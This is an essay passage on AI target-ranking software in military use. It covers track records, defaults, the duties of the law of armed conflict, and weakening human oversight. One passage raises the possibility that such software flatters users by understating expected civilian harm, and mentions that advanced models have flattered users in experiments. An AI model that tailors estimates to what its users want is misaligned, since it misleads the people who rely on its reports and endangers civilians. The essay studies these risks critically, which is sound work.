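### What an officer would need to know

An officer needs to know how the program has performed, and on what sort of target, but does not need to understand how it works. Similarly, a doctor can prescribe a drug without being a chemist, but needs to know how it performed in trials and on what sort of patient.

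*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to express a prediction. A program could display "there is a 90% chance of an uprising", or it could report that in 90 per cent of the cases with the same indicators, observers recorded unrest within a certain number of weeks. The second version lets the reader ask which cases were counted and whether hers is like them. The equivalent for a target list would be "Of the 200 objects in the top 20 of the last ten lists for this district, later checks found 180 to be lawful targets."

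Armies may have few records of this kind. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that, apart from models of physical processes, few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated. They also explain that a good result in one place may not carry over to another. A program that has learned to recognise flooded buildings in pictures of Houston would not necessarily recognise them in Germany, where the landscape looks different. In war the enemy also tries to hide, so the data overrepresent whoever hides badly. Computer vision has improved since their paper came out in 2024, but a better model would still need testing in the place where an army means to use it.

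One program's record also doesn't show how reliable another program is. Wood and colleagues make this point about military AI in general, and one of their examples is Clearview AI, which has offered its face-recognition software to Ukraine. The company claims to have 10 billion images of faces, 2 billion of them from Russian social media, but Wood and colleagues say that the system's overall reliability remains unclear. The size of the collection doesn't show how often the best match is the right man, and if he is not in the collection, the best match will be someone else's face.

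The record must also come from the current version of the system. Klonowska told the University of Amsterdam (2026) that engineers constantly update these systems' data, models and interface, that the updated systems usually can't be adequately tested, and that a small change in the code can have big consequences. Suppose an update reduces the number of lawful targets in the top 20 from 18 to 15. If analysts thoroughly investigate ten objects from the top rows of later lists, they should find two or three unlawful ones instead of one. But about a quarter of the time they will find one or none, and conclude that nothing has changed. If they investigate 50 objects, the chance that they will find five or fewer unlawful ones, and make the same mistake, is under 1 per cent. An army that updates its software every week may never check 50 objects before the next version arrives.

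A change in procedure can make a program's track record just as unreliable. Probasco and colleagues cite +972 Magazine's report that the Israeli military used its targeting systems with extensive oversight before October 2023, and that the policy then changed. "We didn't go through them one by one," a source said. If analysts had been removing the program's mistakes, its good results were partly due to their checks, and nobody could expect those results to continue without them.

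The record is hard to check because a strike often destroys the evidence of what was there, and the army has little reason to investigate the objects it left alone. So analysts would have to take random samples from the top and bottom of the list before any strike, and investigate them with sources that the program did not use. Without the sample from the bottom, nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio or learn whether higher-ranked objects are more likely to be legitimate targets.

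Most of this is a job for headquarters. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, recommends regularly certifying units that use such software and giving each unit an officer responsible for reporting the software's failures. The officer at the screen could then get what she needs from a few lines above the list: what the program sorted by, how often its top rows have been right in this area since the last update, what share of today's flagged objects are probably lawful targets, which evidence the score already includes, and a reminder that nobody has yet considered the people living nearby. If headquarters can't fill in those lines, she should use the order to decide what to look at first and give it no weight in deciding what to strike.

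They would be hardest to fill in at the start of a war, when the program is new to the area and there are no past results from it.

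## Must the person who orders a strike weigh the reasons directly?

Suppose headquarters can fill in those lines, and they show that 90 per cent of the objects in the top 20 of recent lists were lawful targets. The officer now has good grounds for trusting the list, and she could approve all 20 rows without thinking about what or who is in any of them. Levy could say that she was responding to a reason, and Parmer could say that she was following a good rule. One might still think that a person who orders a killing ought to consider the particular people she may kill.

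### Decisions that people should make for themselves

Gingerich offers a way to defend this thought without objecting to nudges in general. He doubts that non-rational influences are always objectionable, since everyone's reasoning depends on some of them, and he finds it strange to demand democratic control over every default. He imagines a city that offers its employees five health insurance plans and changes the default on the advice of public health experts. Most employees would have picked a plan more or less at random, so it is hard to see how the new default wrongs them. He thinks that if the change were troubling, it would be because people ought to make this particular choice by engaging directly with the values at stake.

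Gingerich takes this idea from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin. She thinks it is valuable for people to consider one value somewhat apart from others, so that they can work out what it means to them and respond to the reasons it gives them. Gingerich's example, adapted from Shiffrin's, is a cancer patient choosing between palliative care and aggressive chemotherapy. It may be important that she can think about her health and how long she will live without worrying that one treatment will bankrupt her family or that other people will disapprove.

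Gingerich gives two reasons to doubt that a default is harmless here just because people think hard about such choices anyway. The patient may take the default to mean that her doctors endorse chemotherapy, which makes it harder for her to focus on her own health. The choice is also frightening, so she may treat the default as authoritative to avoid facing it. He grants that sparing patients this anxiety can be worthwhile, but we might collectively think it more important that they face the choice.

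An officer who finds it distressing to decide whether a family will die may be relieved to see "approve" already selected, but the family bears the risk.

Shiffrin's reason for valuing direct engagement doesn't fit the officer very well, though. The patient is working out what a value means to her because the life is her own, whereas an officer is not supposed to settle how much a stranger's life means to her personally. If the officer ought to engage directly with the reasons for a strike, this must be mainly because of what she owes the strangers.

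She is more like a juror than like the patient. Courts try to protect jurors from influences such as public anger so that they will decide on the evidence. Suppose a court gave its jurors a verdict form with "guilty" already ticked because 90 per cent of its defendants are guilty. The jurors could cross out the tick, and the statistic behind it would be true, but nearly everyone would object, partly because the form would probably lead to more wrongful convictions. They might also think that a defendant is entitled to have somebody consider his own case, not only the record of people like him.

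### Killing for the right reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised a related objection to autonomous weapons. They argued that even if a machine's decisions were as good as a human's, or better, the machine could not make them for the right reasons, so its decisions would be morally deficient in at least one respect.

Unlike a machine, an officer can act for the right reasons, so we have to ask whether she did. Suppose that row 3 of a target list is a man who commands a rocket crew and is alone in a farmhouse. One officer reads his file, learns this, and approves the strike. Now suppose instead that a colleague approves it without reading the file, because the row is near the top of a list with a good record. The man dies in both cases. But the colleague believes only that there is *some* good reason to attack the farmhouse. She can't have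 acted on the fact that he commands a rocket crew, because she didn't know it.

This doesn't mean she has to discover the facts herself. If an analyst had told her what the man does, she could have acted on that fact. His place on the list can't help her in the same way, because she can't learn from it which facts put him there.

The colleague had the final say and was sincerely committed to attacking only lawful targets. On Enoch's account, her decision was still not fully autonomous, because a good explanation of why she struck that farmhouse would have to mention row 3.

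How much autonomy the person who orders a strike has lost depends on what else she would have noticed. If she glanced at each photograph and would have stopped at a school, her commitment to sparing schools explains why she struck none. But the machine's ranking of targets still explains why she struck this man rather than the one on row 12.

But Enoch is describing a value in the officer's own life, and its loss does not by itself wrong the man in the farmhouse. An army also could not function if everyone involved in a strike had to weigh the reasons for it. A gun crew fires at coordinates without knowing what is there, and few people think that every loader should read the file on the target. The requirement is more plausible for the person or people who decide that a particular target will be attacked.

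### Duties to verify, take precautions and judge the harm

The law of armed conflict places its main duties on those who plan or decide on an attack. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, they must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must take all feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must not launch a disproportionate attack. If several military targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one they expect to endanger civilians least. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but lawyers widely regard the rule of proportionality as binding on every state.

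Several of these duties require people to act, and a good result does not show that anyone did. If the second officer had the file and time to read it, she arguably failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, even though the man was a lawful one. A 90 per cent record doesn't excuse her from checks that might find the two unlawful objects we would expect among the 20. She also can't choose the target that endangers civilians least if she never compares row 2 with row 12.

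Proportionality needs a different kind of judgement because it is a standard rather than a rule. A camera can enforce a speed limit, but somebody has to judge whether a driver was careless on a particular road in the rain. There is no common measure for weighing the lives of a family against the destruction of a radar, so lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available before the attack, though two reasonable commanders may still disagree.

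A program that rated strikes as proportionate or disproportionate could learn from past cases which strikes commanders accepted. Its rating would be some evidence of what commanders would probably decide about this family, but nobody would yet have judged whether killing them would be excessive.

Armies have used numbers to help with this judgement before. American forces had cut-off values for expected civilian deaths, and a commander needed approval from someone more senior for any strike expected to exceed the cut-off. The values were meant to send harder cases up the chain of command, but an officer could easily come to treat any number of deaths below the cut-off as acceptable. The Pentagon had reportedly dropped the values from its doctrine by 2018.

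The law does not clearly require the officer at the screen to make all these judgements herself. A commander may rely on analysts and lawyers, as commanders did before they had such software. The danger is that a judgement goes unmade because each person assumes someone else has made it. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examine the reported Israeli use of such software and argue that it is increasingly involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets. They criticise the assumption that it merely assists people, and think it could limit people's involvement in legally significant decisions or even exclude people from them.

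### Is a correct decision enough?

Someone could reply that the people in a building are owed a correct decision, however little thought went into it. Suppose, with invented figures, that officers who study every file wrongly approve 30 of every 1,000 candidates, while officers who mostly follow a well-tested list wrongly approve 12. An army that required its officers to study every file would carry out 18 more wrongful strikes per 1,000 candidates so that they could act for better reasons, which would be hard to defend to the victims' relatives.

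Enoch's comparison with archery supports this reply, because he adds in a note that an archer should perhaps give absolute priority to hitting the target. He thinks it would be "objectionably fetishistic" to accept a lower chance of a hit in order to make the hit more of an achievement. An officer who refused a more accurate list because she wanted the decision to be more fully hers would make a similar mistake, with other people's lives at stake.

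Warnings about nearby civilians are a good test, because they steer officers and most people would want armies to have them. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical program that ranks targets for analysts and gives a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each. If the estimate turned red when people were likely to be nearby, it would draw the officer's attention to something she ought to weigh, and she might ask who these people are or whether the strike could wait until they leave. In their example, a target is about to move, and the only weapon available in time has a larger blast. With an updated estimate, the officers and a military lawyer can weigh the added danger to civilians against the chance that the target will escape.

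Software might also catch errors that people miss. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, several targeting experts hope it could check targets against public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. If the school in Minab was marked on a public map, such a check might have prompted someone to look again.

But officers may learn to approve every row without red on it. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) apply an idea from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman to targeting software. He observed that people build the best story they can from the information in front of them and ignore what is missing. An officer may therefore take a missing warning to mean that nobody is there, when it may mean only that no sensor has covered the area.

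In an invented example, 20 of 100 candidate targets have a family nearby. Without any warnings, officers find 10 of these families through their own checks. A new program then puts warnings on 16 of the 20. Officers now check the unmarked targets less carefully and find only 1 of the other 4 families, so they know of 17 families instead of 10. The warnings have helped, even though the officers think less about each target.

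Then displaced people move into buildings that the program classifies as empty, and it marks only 4 of the 20 families. Officers with the same relaxed habits find a quarter of the other 16, which is 4, so they know of 8 families in total, fewer than they found without the program.

| | Families found with good warnings | Families found with poor warnings |
|---|---|---|
| No program | 10 | 10 |
| Program, and officers check unmarked rows less | 17 | 8 |
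| Program, and officers check unmarked rows as before | 18 | 12 |

A person who cares only about results should therefore want both the warnings and continued checks by officers. The checks add little while the program works well, but they help a great deal when it fails. Rosen and Anderson-Samways mention that the program could also fail by giving people the answers they want, as AI systems sometimes do. It might understate the expected civilian harm when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. Researchers have observed advanced models flattering users in experiments, but that doesn't establish that any targeting system does it.

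The appeal to results also needs a way of telling which decisions were correct. Investigators may discover after a strike that the dead man was not a fighter, so we can compare two ways of identifying fighters by counting their mistakes. But they can't discover in the same way that nine civilian deaths were excessive for destroying a radar, because somebody has to judge that. Any sensible commander would agree about a few clear cases, but in the others we can only say that the software got it right if a person has weighed the harm against the advantage.

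Someone other than the officer at the screen could weigh the reasons. A panel of experienced commanders could review a sample of past strikes without time pressure, and might judge them better than a tired officer at night. If the panel endorsed nearly everything the software had recommended, that would be some reason to trust the software in similar cases. But the panel would not have considered the people in the next building the software recommends striking, and whether their case is similar is a matter of judgement.

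### Assurances that a human decides

American officials mostly give assurances about who decides on strikes and say less about how they decide. Hegseth told senators that humans make the decisions. In the report NDTV carried, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. An officer who confirms 20 rows without reading them would still be in the loop, and the assurance does not specify which decisions count as critical.

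The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". To check whether the Pentagon keeps that promise, one would need to know what the officers considered, as well as who approved each strike.

Bloomberg's report was mainly about a revised targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish. A new chapter on the future describes current systems, in which a human initiates actions, and envisions systems in which AI initiates them while a human monitors. The chapter adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems.

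If officers moved from initiating actions to monitoring them, the default would become something like approval by exception, and a busy or unsure officer would allow an action by doing nothing. The chapter is a forecast, and the doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. It holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. The official's assurance may be accurate today, but the doctrine plans for a time when it may not be.

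Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, requires reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it does not cover decision-support systems. Reviewers could therefore examine a weapon closely and ignore the program that put the target on an officer's screen. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think such software has escaped scrutiny because people presume that it preserves human judgment, when it actually structures the decision before any human is involved.

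The law still applies to the software despite this gap, because the duties to verify a target and take precautions apply however an army found it. But there is no requirement to establish, before officers use a particular screen, that they can exercise judgement with it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive, name one person as accountable for each engagement that involves such software, and require operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. Much would depend on how the Pentagon defined a careful review, because it is much easier to record that an officer ticked a box than that she thought about the target.

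A presidential memorandum in 2026 created an opportunity for such a change by giving the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. But the update need not mention decision support, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observes that there is no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means. The department is meanwhile creating a command for autonomous warfare. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the memo's deadlines came two months after Hegseth proposed the command.

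### Extending meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons often demand "meaningful human control". In 2013 the campaign group Article 36 used the idea to distinguish real control from a merely formal human presence. Amoroso and colleagues argue that the same demand should apply to decision-support systems. Users would have to be able to check whether the software has perceived things correctly, form well-informed judgements about its recommendations, assess the likely effects of acting on them, and filter them. The officer with 20 rows can filter the recommendations, but she has no good basis for doing so.

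Weighing the reasons directly takes time, which the software is supposed to save. Amoroso and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with nuclear early warning. A missile usually arrives within 30 minutes of its launch. A program that spotted launches sooner could give leaders longer to think, but verifying its warnings could use up the extra time. People would have to verify each one because even a very accurate program may occasionally raise a false alarm, with catastrophic consequences if leaders believe it.

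According to the press reports that Amoroso and colleagues rely on, much of the time pressure in Gaza came from superiors, who judged staff on how many targets they produced. A headquarters cannot postpone the arrival of an incoming missile, but it can often postpone a strike on a building or approve fewer strikes.

The proposed safeguards are clear responsibilities along the chain of command, training that makes officers sceptical of the software, and interfaces that slow people down when the stakes are high. These interfaces are also a form of choice architecture. For example, a screen could keep the "approve" button inactive until the officer has typed who she expects to find in the building. This might make her think about those people, or she might type "nobody" out of habit. An army could find out by planting mistakes in the software's recommendations and checking whether officers catch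 them.

Amoroso and colleagues want states to adopt these measures by treaty. They admit that a treaty is unlikely and would settle for putting the measures in national doctrine and military manuals, which an army can revise when it wants to act faster.

Their case rests on three roles they think humans must play when armed forces use such systems: catching the system's failures, being accountable and exercising moral agency. They consider catching failures particularly important for decision support. This is probably the argument most likely to persuade a commander, but it depends on people catching failures in practice. If trials showed that officers usually overruled the software when it was right, the same argument would be a reason to stop them from doing so.

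People can also be held accountable for decisions they did not control. Gingerich notes that people who simply accept a default often blame themselves for the result, because blaming the arrangement would mean admitting to themselves that their own agency was defective. An officer might likewise take the blame for strikes that the ranking had largely determined, which would give her superiors somebody to hold responsible.

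To act as a moral agent, the person who orders a strike must recognise that she is deciding whether people will die, and consider the reasons against it. In 2024 an American strike in Iraq killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. According to CIGI, he is the first person known to the public to have died in an airstrike for which officials admitted using AI to help with targeting. The public does not know how much anyone deliberated before that strike. Relatives often want to know why someone died. An officer who had considered the target and the people around it could tell them what she had believed and why she thought the strike was worth the risk. If she had relied only on a ranking, she would have to refer them to whoever built the ranking.
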